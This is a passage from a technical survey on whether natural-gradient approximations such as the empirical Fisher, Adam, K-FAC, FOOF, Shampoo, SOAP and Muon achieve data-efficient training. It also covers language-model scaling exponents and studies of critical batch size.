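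A coin example with a batch of one flip shows why this is harmful. Let the parameter be the log-odds of heads, and suppose that the true probability of heads and the estimate p are both 0.9. With y = 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the gradient is p − y and the empirical Fisher is its square, so the step is α/(y − p). Heads raises the log-odds by 10α, while tails lowers it by only 1.1α. Because nine flips in ten are heads, the estimate drifts from the correct value towards 1, and more data cannot correct this.

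The improved version reduces each example's loss in proportion to the squared gradient of that loss with respect to the network's outputs. For the coin, the step becomes α(y − p). At the correct probability, p = 0.9, heads raises the log-odds by 0.1α and tails lowers them by 0.9α, so the steps average to zero. With squared error and one output, the correction removes the factor r² and recovers F exactly. In classification, the corrected matrix still differs from F. For the coin, it lacks the factor p(1 − p).

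To measure how close a step d comes to the natural gradient in a large model, Wu and colleagues use

γ = √(dᵀF d) / |dᵀ∇h|.

The natural gradient direction gives the smallest possible γ. Computing it takes only the product of F and d, so F itself is never stored.

They tested 15 fine-tuning setups, 14 with the language model T5 and one with an image classifier. Some trained small matrices added to the network (LoRA), while others trained only a set of input vectors (prompt tuning). At the end of each training epoch, they calculated γ for 100 random batches of 160 examples. For most of training, the empirical Fisher was further from the natural gradient than the plain gradient was. The improved version came closest, ahead of F estimated with one drawn label per input. The average test scores were:

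| Setup | Standard optimiser | Gradient descent | Empirical Fisher | F from drawn labels | Improved version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, prompt tuning | 77.1 (Adafactor) | 67.4 | 48.1 | 69.7 | 79.3 |
| T5, LoRA | 80.1 (AdamW) | 77.3 | 63.1 | 76.5 | 79.3 |
| Image classifier, LoRA | 93.9 (AdamW) | 91.3 | 31.0 | 92.8 | 94.3 |

The comparison favours the improved version because all three Fisher methods used almost no damping, which suits only the improved version. With the best damping, F from drawn labels came about as close to the natural gradient as the improved version did, and the empirical Fisher came closer than the plain gradient did. But the best damping value changed a lot between tasks and during training, so it would be hard to find in practice.

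The exact version of the method needs too much memory when a network has many trainable parameters. In preliminary experiments, adding the correction to a version of K-FAC that uses observed labels also brought its steps closer to the natural gradient.

### Why Adam is not natural gradient descent

Adam divides each component of a smoothed gradient by the square root of a running average of that component's squared gradients. The average uses observed labels, so it estimates the diagonal of the empirical Fisher. Adam also departs from natural gradient descent by keeping only the diagonal and taking the square root. Some researchers nevertheless present it as a natural gradient method that needs little computation, because its inventors, Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, described the average as an approximation to the diagonal of F.

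A diagonal matrix cannot represent relationships between parameters. In a linear regression with two inputs of variance one and a correlation of 0.99, F has eigenvalues of 1.99 and 0.01, so the curvature is about 200 times larger along one eigenvector than along the other. But both diagonal entries of F are 1, so dividing the gradient by them, or by their square roots, leaves it unchanged.

The square root matters even without such correlations. In the earlier example with two means, the curvatures are 100 and 1. Natural gradient descent divides the gradients by 100 and 1, but Adam's rule divides them by about 10 and 1 near the optimum, which corrects only part of the difference. Without momentum, and with steps that shrink as c/k with the best choice of c, Adam's rule would need about 2.5 times as many examples as an efficient method, and plain gradient descent would need about 15 times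 as many.

*On the Parameterization of Second-Order Optimization Effective Towards the Infinite Width* (2023) mentions studies that raise F to a power between 0 and 1 before inverting it. Using a square root is therefore not unusual, but Amari's proof requires the full inverse.

Early in training, when successive gradients are similar, the square root is close to the size of the gradient. Adam then moves each parameter by about the same amount and uses little more than the gradient's sign. Kunstner and colleagues note that this avoids the empirical Fisher's badly scaled steps but takes Adam further from the natural gradient. They suggest that methods based on the empirical Fisher may instead succeed because the matrix contains information about gradient noise, which could be used to shorten steps in noisy directions.

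Paka-Hegde (2026), in *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?*, tried to measure the difference with γ, but the study adds little evidence. Its largest network had 692 parameters. Paka-Hegde also treats γ = 0 as perfect agreement, but the smallest possible γ is 1/√(∇hᵀF⁻¹∇h), which rises as the gradient shrinks. The reported values of around 1,000 therefore do not show that Adam drifted away from the natural gradient. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing different methods at the same parameters.

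### Does K-FAC work because it approximates F?

Benzing (2022), in *Gradient Descent on Neurons and its Link to Approximate Second-Order Optimization*, found that K-FAC makes more progress per step than exact natural gradient descent. This is evidence against the explanation that K-FAC works because it approximates the exact method.

In the main experiment, Benzing trained a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, for ten passes in batches of 100. He compared K-FAC with natural gradient steps that used the exact F of each batch, tuning each method separately. K-FAC reached a training loss 10 to 20 times lower than the exact steps did, and the result was similar on handwritten digits.

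K-FAC's running averages draw on more data than a single batch, so Benzing also tested other explanations:

- **More data for the curvature.** K-FAC still won when it used only the current batch, and also when the exact method estimated F from up to 4,000 data points.
- **Noise in F or the gradient.** With 1,000 training images, Benzing computed both exactly at every step. Natural gradient descent then beat gradient descent with momentum, but K-FAC beat both.
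- **Ignoring the links between layers.** K-FAC also won in a network with one layer, where there are no such links, and against exact layer-wise blocks in a three-layer network.

The difference came from the damping. When Benzing added μI to the product A ⊗ G instead of damping each factor, K-FAC did no better than ordinary gradient descent.

A calculation suggests why this matters so much. Take two directions in which G has the same small eigenvalue, 0.0001, while A has eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01. Let μ be 0.01 and π be 1:

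| Damping | Divisor where A is 100 | Divisor where A is 0.01 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 10,000 |
| μI added to the product | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Each factor damped separately | 10 | 0.011 | 910 |

Ordinary damping makes the two divisors almost equal, so the method behaves much like gradient descent. Separate damping suppresses the differences in G but keeps most of the differences in A.

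Benzing therefore proposed dropping G altogether. The resulting method, FOOF, performs gradient descent on the outputs of neurons instead of on their weights. It looks for the weight change that moves a layer's outputs s as closely as possible along their negative gradients for all examples in the batch. This is a linear regression, and apart from damping its solution is

ΔW = −α (∇h) A⁻¹,

which is the K-FAC step without G⁻¹. It uses no curvature of the loss at all, because A depends only on the layer's inputs.

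When Benzing compared single steps along K-FAC's path, FOOF made at least as much progress as K-FAC, and each FOOF step was about 1.5 times faster in the fully connected network. FOOF also often beat K-FAC in full training runs, including on a larger convolutional network, but K-FAC did slightly better on autoencoders.

The controls are strong evidence that K-FAC's success in these networks does not depend on closely approximating F. But Benzing used constant step sizes and damping, whereas Martens and Grosse adapt both. A better damping rule might help the exact method more than it helps K-FAC. The experiments also measured training loss over repeated passes through the data, so they do not test whether either method uses data efficiently.

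### Later work on layers and neurons

Theory gives K-FAC some support as an approximation in very wide networks. Zhang and colleagues proved that its training loss converges to zero at an exponential rate in the same kind of two-layer ReLU network that their theorem for exact natural gradients covers. K-FAC's speed depends on how evenly the inputs vary in different directions, and it matches the speed of the exact method after a suitable transformation of the inputs. This result does not explain why K-FAC did better than exact natural gradients in Benzing's networks.

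*Simple Linear Neuron Boosting* (2025) also focuses on neurons. It measures a weight change by the average squared change in each neuron's output and does not try to approximate F. If the output is just the weighted sum of the inputs, this measure uses the same matrix A as FOOF. The paper places the method between gradient descent and natural gradient descent.

Dufort-Labbé, Bacon and colleagues (2026), in *Layerwise LQR for Geometry-Aware Optimization of Deep Networks*, try to keep more of F than K-FAC does, since K-FAC discards the links between layers before it calculates the step. They first rewrite the exact natural gradient step as a control problem in which each layer's weight change affects all later layers. Solving this problem exactly is impractical for large networks, so they train a separate preconditioner for each layer to do as well as possible on it.

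On image classification and translation, their method improved training, often improved test performance and added only modest computing time. This suggests that the links between layers can be useful, but it does not refute Benzing, because the comparisons do not isolate how much of the gain comes from following the natural gradient more closely.

### Whether averaging could restore efficiency

Averaging the parameters could in principle make several of these methods efficient without a better approximation of F, because the averaged parameters have the same limiting covariance for any fixed, positive-definite preconditioner. This holds if the steps shrink more slowly than 1/k, the examples are fresh, the problem is realizable, F is invertible and the parameters reach the optimum. If the preconditioner changes during training, it must also converge, and the noise in the current gradient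 must not bias the step.

The table assumes these other conditions. "Settles" means that the estimate converges as training continues.

| Approximation | Assumption it breaks | Efficient with 1/k steps alone? | Efficient with averaging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant damping | The preconditioner is F⁻¹ | No | Yes |
| K-FAC or unit-wise blocks | F is complete and exact | Generally no | Yes, if the estimate settles |
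| FOOF | The preconditioner is F⁻¹ | Generally no | Yes, if A settles |
| Empirical Fisher from past batches | F uses the model's labels | Yes, if the estimate settles | Yes, if the estimate settles |
| Empirical Fisher from the current batch | The preconditioner is independent of the gradient noise | No | Generally no, because the steps are biased |
| Adam | The preconditioner is F⁻¹ | Generally no | Yes, if its running average settles |

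K-FAC and Adam do not meet the condition in the last column with their usual settings. Both give each new batch a fixed weight, so their estimates never stop fluctuating. Martens and Grosse averaged the parameters in their K-FAC experiments, but their moving average gave each new set of parameters a weight of 1%, so it reduced the noise without removing it.

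## From 2019: second-order training of large models

Fisher efficiency, with or without averaging, is an asymptotic property, so it matters for large models only if their training reaches the asymptotic regime. Language models are a good test because researchers have measured how their loss falls with more data, and many of these models see most of their training text only once. Seeing text once fits the theorem's assumption of fresh examples much better than repeated passes over a fixed data set do.

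A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average negative log-probability it assigns to the correct token, in nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

### How the loss falls with more data

Researchers often summarise many training runs with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A / N^ν + C / D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the cost of a limited model size. With N fixed, only the last term changes as data is added. Amari's theorem implies a β of 1.

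Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues estimated β at 0.28 in 2022 from the Chinchilla training runs. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to the same runs in 2024 and got 0.37. More recent estimates lie in between. Schaipp got 0.336 from another large collection of runs (*How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, 2026). Liu and Gore followed individual Pythia models during training and found exponents between 0.31 and 0.37 in four models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters (*Neural Scaling Universality*, 2026). They measured training time as the sum of the learning rates (step sizes) over all steps, which they argue is roughly proportional to D in well-tuned runs.

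| Estimate | Exponent | Data needed to halve the last term |
|---|---|---|
| Amari's theorem | 1 | 2 times as much |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.28 | 12 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.37 | 7 times |
| Schaipp | 0.336 | 8 times |
| Liu and Gore, single models | 0.31 to 0.37 | 7 to 9 times |

These exponents depend on the fitted formula. When Schaipp used separate terms for batch size and number of steps, the implied data exponent dropped to 0.079, but that fit also put the irreducible loss at about zero, which is impossible for real text. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) similarly finds that the model-size exponent changes by nearly a factor of two if the fit leaves out the irreducible loss. The estimates are therefore unreliable in the second decimal place, but none is close to 1.

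An exponent this low is hard to explain if the parameters are already near their best values. In the asymptotic regime, a wrong model changes the constant in the 1/k law but not the exponent, and in Watanabe's result redundant parameters do not change the exponent either. The main exception is a step size too small for the flattest directions, but then the starting error still dominates in those directions, so training has not reached the asymptotic regime there.

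*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li and Maddison, 2026) shows how error remaining from the start of training can produce a power law. It models training as noisy gradient descent on a quadratic loss with infinitely many directions. In the n-th direction, the curvature is proportional to n^(−q) and the starting loss is proportional to n^(−p). A model with N parameters can move only in the first N directions.

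After K steps, gradient descent has mostly learned the directions whose curvature is above some multiple of 1/K. There are about K^(1/q) of these. The starting losses in the remaining directions add up to a multiple of

K^(−(p − 1)/q).

If q = 1 and p = 4/3, for example, the exponent is ⅓. The loss in each direction shrinks exponentially, but there are flatter directions left to learn until training has learned all N. Noise then dominates the loss, which can follow the 1/k law if the steps shrink suitably.

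Li and Maddison fitted this model to small runs and tested it on language models of up to 2 billion parameters, trained with up to about 1,000 times as much computation. It predicted their losses well, with much smaller errors than the Chinchilla formula. This supports the model as a description of training, although other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

Liu and Gore propose one such mechanism, attributing the exponent of ⅓ to the softmax function, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities. When the correct predictions are nearly certain, the softmax's gradients shrink as a power of training time, largely regardless of the data. In their view, the number of steps limits training more than the amount of unique text does, and reusing text could reduce the loss further. If so, current optimisers leave some of the information in each example unused. Liu and Gore present this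 as a hypothesis that needs more testing.

The efficient excess loss, n/(2k), also indicates how far training is from the asymptotic regime. Suppose a model has a billion parameters and each token counts as one independent example. After 20 billion tokens, n/(2k) is 0.025 nats, while the data term in Besiroglu and colleagues' formula is 0.36. After 200 billion tokens, the figures are 0.0025 and 0.15, so the ratio has grown from 14 to 61. A better optimiser would not necessarily remove the whole difference, because the n/(2k) formula is valid only near the optimum and tokens from the same document are not independent.

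### The noisy quadratic model

Curvature could still help before the asymptotic regime. *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* studies this with a noisy quadratic model, a simpler predecessor of Li and Maddison's. For a direction with curvature h, single-example noise variance c and starting loss ℓ₀, the expected loss after t steps is

(1 − αh)^(2t) ℓ₀ + [1 − (1 − αh)^(2t)] · αc / (2B(2 − αh)),

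where α is a constant step size and B is now the batch size. The first part is the starting-point term, and the second approaches a noise floor. Dividing the gradient by the curvature speeds up the first part in flat directions but raises their noise floor. Larger batches lower the floor, so the model predicts that preconditioning is most useful when batches are large.

The main simulation has 10,000 directions with curvatures of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. The noise variance equals the curvature, as in a realizable problem, and the target is an excess loss of 0.01. Any method needs at least about 500,000 examples to reach that target, according to the n/(2k) formula.

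With exact gradients, plain gradient descent needs about 6,700 steps to reach the target, because the steepest direction limits its step size, while natural gradient descent needs one. With small batches, plain gradient descent needs close to the minimum of 500,000 examples if its step sizes follow an optimised schedule. Natural gradient descent can also reach the target with 500,000 examples, by using them all in a single step. In this model, preconditioning therefore saves thousands of consecutive steps but hardly any data.

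Second-order methods can do worse than plain gradient descent when batches are small. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) proved that gradient descent can beat Newton's method when each batch is a single example, yet lose to it on the same problem when one batch contains all the data, even if each method uses its best step size and momentum.

An example with 1,000 training examples shows why. The steep direction has curvature 100, no noise and a starting error of 1. The flat direction has curvature 1, noise variance 1 and a starting error of 0.1. With the best constant step size for each method, the final losses are:

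| Use of the 1,000 examples | Plain gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps, one example each | 0.0006 | 0.0017 |
| One step with all examples | 0.0049 | 0.0005 |

With single examples, Newton's method needs a fairly large step to remove the error in the steep direction, and the same step size lets more noise into the flat one. Plain gradient descent corrects the steep direction quickly even with tiny steps. When all the examples are in one batch, there is little noise, and only Newton's method can correct both directions in one step. (The noise here does not match the curvature, so the problem is not realizable.)

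Tests on image classifiers and a small Transformer agreed with the main prediction. The 2019 study tuned every method separately at each batch size, with 100 or 200 trials. K-FAC always benefited from the largest batches. On some tasks, Adam and K-FAC also needed fewer steps than plain gradient descent at the smallest batch sizes.

### Batch sizes in language-model training

Whether this prediction matters for language models depends on how large a batch they can use efficiently. Doubling the batch halves the number of steps needed up to roughly a point called the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches waste data.

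In 2018, Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed estimating the critical batch size as the total variance of the single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the average gradient. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues measured it directly. They continued training from checkpoints of two OLMo language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, using several batch sizes for each checkpoint. They then looked for the largest batch that still gave about the same loss after 2 billion more tokens.

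The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, grew quickly and then levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. The estimate from gradient noise was too low by several orders of magnitude. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) also treats the noise formula as a useful intuition rather than an exact estimate.

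Studies that compare whole training runs find smaller values, partly because they include the early phase:

- *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a rule from Hanlin Zhang and colleagues, in which the critical batch size is 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens. This gives about 0.4 million tokens for a run on 1 billion tokens and 4 million for a run on 152 billion.
- *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports runs on 10.4 billion tokens. The best losses for batches of 256,000 to 1 million tokens were within 0.001 of each other, and a batch of 2 million was within 0.004.
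- Schaipp finds that the best batch size grows roughly as D^0.57 and hardly depends on model size. Staying within a range of about a factor of four around it wastes at most 5% of the computation.

The older theory also implies that a batch of one always uses data most efficiently, but Schaipp notes that the best batch is much larger with AdamW (Adam with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights). *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) argues that the theory also fails for a common schedule that keeps the learning rate constant for most of training.

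Despite these disagreements, long training runs can clearly use batches of millions of tokens without losing much data efficiency. The noisy quadratic model predicts that preconditioning helps in this situation. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) provides further support by showing that the learning rate in use gets closer to the largest stable one as batches grow, which suggests that curvature is replacing noise as the main limit on the step size. Data sets for which the learning rate approached its stable maximum at larger batch sizes also tended to have larger critical batch sizes.

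Increasing the batch size during training can also save steps, without changing the optimiser. Merrill and colleagues did this as the critical batch size grew, and their 1-billion-parameter model reached a slightly better loss than the original run with 43% fewer steps.

### Shampoo, SOAP and Muon

Three newer optimisers have become the main alternatives to Adam for such runs. All of them treat the weights of a layer as a matrix. Let M be the gradient for that matrix on the current batch. Shampoo keeps two running sums and uses them to transform the gradient from both sides:

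L ← L + MMᵀ, R ← R + MᵀM,

ΔW = −α L^(−1/4) M R^(−1/4).

L and R have the same shapes as K-FAC's two factors, but Shampoo builds them from batch gradients at the observed labels, so it is closer to the empirical Fisher than to F. Shampoo also takes a square root, as Adam does. Doubling every gradient multiplies L and R by four, so their inverse fourth roots together halve the doubled gradient and the step stays the same.

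SOAP rotates the gradient into the eigenbases of L and R, applies Adam there and rotates the result back. In the earlier regression with two strongly correlated inputs, one direction had 200 times the curvature of another. Adam could adjust for this difference only after a rotation into those directions, and its square root would still correct only part of it, leaving a ratio of about 14.

Muon doesn't estimate F at all. It first averages recent gradients (momentum). If the singular value decomposition of this average is USVᵀ, the step is

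ΔW = −α UVᵀ,

so Muon keeps the gradient's directions but makes all their sizes equal. In practice, it uses a quick approximation that avoids computing the decomposition.

Muon's step is also steepest descent, but under a different norm from Amari's. Amari limited the length of a step d as measured by dᵀF d. Muon limits the largest singular value of ΔW and takes the step that most reduces the linear approximation to the loss. The largest singular value is the most the step can change the layer's output for an input of length one. This norm doesn't depend on the data or the model's probabilities. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues also describe Adam, Shampoo and K-FAC as steepest descent under various structured norms.

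Without momentum, Muon is the same as Shampoo without its running sums. If L = MMᵀ and R = MᵀM, the inverse fourth roots of L and R cancel the singular values of M, which leaves UVᵀ.

Muon's transformation is not linear in the gradient, so the theorems about preconditioned gradient descent do not cover it. For a single weight, it keeps only the gradient's sign. Suppose Muon learns the log-odds of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, using one flip per step and no momentum. Each head raises the log-odds by α and each tail lowers them by α, whatever the current estimate, so they drift upwards forever. Larger batches and momentum reduce this bias by averaging the gradients before Muon takes the sign.

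### Full Gauss-Newton steps in language models

Shampoo and SOAP only roughly approximate curvature, so a more exact method might do much better. Abreu, Kakade and colleagues tested this in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2025), training language models with 45 million and 150 million parameters using the full Gauss-Newton matrix, which equals F for a language model's usual loss.

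At each step, they replaced the network with its linear approximation and the loss with a quadratic one. They minimised the result by running Muon on many small batches, without ever computing the matrix itself. They then used a line search to choose how far to move the parameters.

The baselines were AdamW, Muon and SOAP. For the smaller model, Abreu and colleagues tuned each baseline's learning rate, weight decay and averaging settings at every batch size, but they tuned fewer settings for the larger model. For the Gauss-Newton method, they also chose among three learning-rate schedules and several kinds of regularisation. All runs began with a short warm-up using AdamW.

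In the main comparison, they used such large batches that increasing them further would hardly have reduced the number of steps. The last column multiplies the batch size by the number of steps:

| Method | Batch, in tokens | Steps to a loss of 3.25 | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Gauss-Newton | 240 million | 54 | 13 billion |
| Gauss-Newton, each layer separately | 120 million | 78 | 9 billion |
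| SOAP | 240 million | 292 | 70 billion |
| Muon | 40 million | about 860 | 35 billion |

The layerwise version ignores all links between layers and still comes fairly close to the full method. This suggests that better curvature estimates within each layer could provide most of the benefit.

The implementation took fewer steps but was about 1.5 times slower than ordinary training with AdamW or Muon. For the larger model, each small batch contained about 131,000 tokens, so a Gauss-Newton step with 240 million tokens included about 1,800 sequential Muon steps. The 54 Gauss-Newton steps therefore included nearly 100,000 Muon steps in total.

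The token savings also appear only with huge batches, which waste data. When all methods trained the 150-million-parameter model on 3 billion tokens, Gauss-Newton performed about as well as SOAP for batches of up to 4 million tokens. With a batch of 120 million, it reached a loss of 3.45 in 20 steps, while AdamW's loss was above 4.4. But AdamW reached 3.40 from the same amount of data with batches of 1.2 million. Gauss-Newton uses large batches much better, but these results do not show that it learns more from a given amount of text than existing methods do with well-chosen batches.

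### Comparisons between optimisers

Independent comparisons of optimisers are useful because inventors can easily tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. The AlgoPerf benchmark scores optimisers by how quickly they reach a target on fixed hardware. Abreu and colleagues report that Shampoo won the AlgoPerf competition by 28% over Adam. This is evidence that Shampoo reduces wall-clock time even though its steps take more computation, but it does not show whether Shampoo needs fewer distinct examples.

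The October 2026 comparison by Dang and colleagues is more informative about data use, because every run used the same number of tokens, about 1.7 billion. They trained a small language model, with about 85 million parameters in its hidden weight matrices, using Adam, Lion (another sign-based optimiser), Muon, SOAP and Shampoo. They tuned each method separately at batch sizes of 128,000, 512,000, 1 million and 2 million tokens.

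SOAP had the lowest loss at the three smaller batch sizes, by up to 0.012 nats. At a batch size of 2 million tokens, it ranked third, with a loss 0.021 nats higher than Shampoo's. Muon's loss was 0.0035 nats lower than Shampoo's at 512,000 tokens but 0.0037 nats higher at 2 million. Such reversals can't be seen in a benchmark that uses a single batch size, such as AlgoPerf.

A second experiment suggests that a few steep directions cause much of the difficulty with large batches. Dang and colleagues switched a Muon run from batches of 128,000 tokens to 2 million and raised the learning rate by the usual square-root rule, which made the loss worse. Keeping the small-batch updates in only the 768 steepest directions, out of 85 million, removed 35% to 59.5% of the damage over the next 134 million tokens. Doing the same in 768 random directions removed at most 3%. The benefit disappeared near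 the end of training, when the learning rate was falling.

Reaching a lower loss on the same amount of fresh text is a gain in data efficiency, unlike taking fewer steps by using larger batches. At this scale, the gains among the leading methods are small. SOAP's lead of 0.012 nats is worth roughly 4% more training text by Besiroglu and colleagues' formula. The lead is also not evidence of Fisher efficiency because, as Dang and colleagues note, language-model runs of this kind stay far from convergence.

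Abreu and colleagues cite a larger gain over Adam from a 2025 study by Jingyuan Liu and colleagues, in which Muon improved on AdamW by 50% in models of up to 16 billion parameters. Liu and Gore interpret that result as a constant-factor speedup with a similar scaling exponent. If so, Muon would move along the same slow power law faster than Adam, without reaching the 1/k phase.
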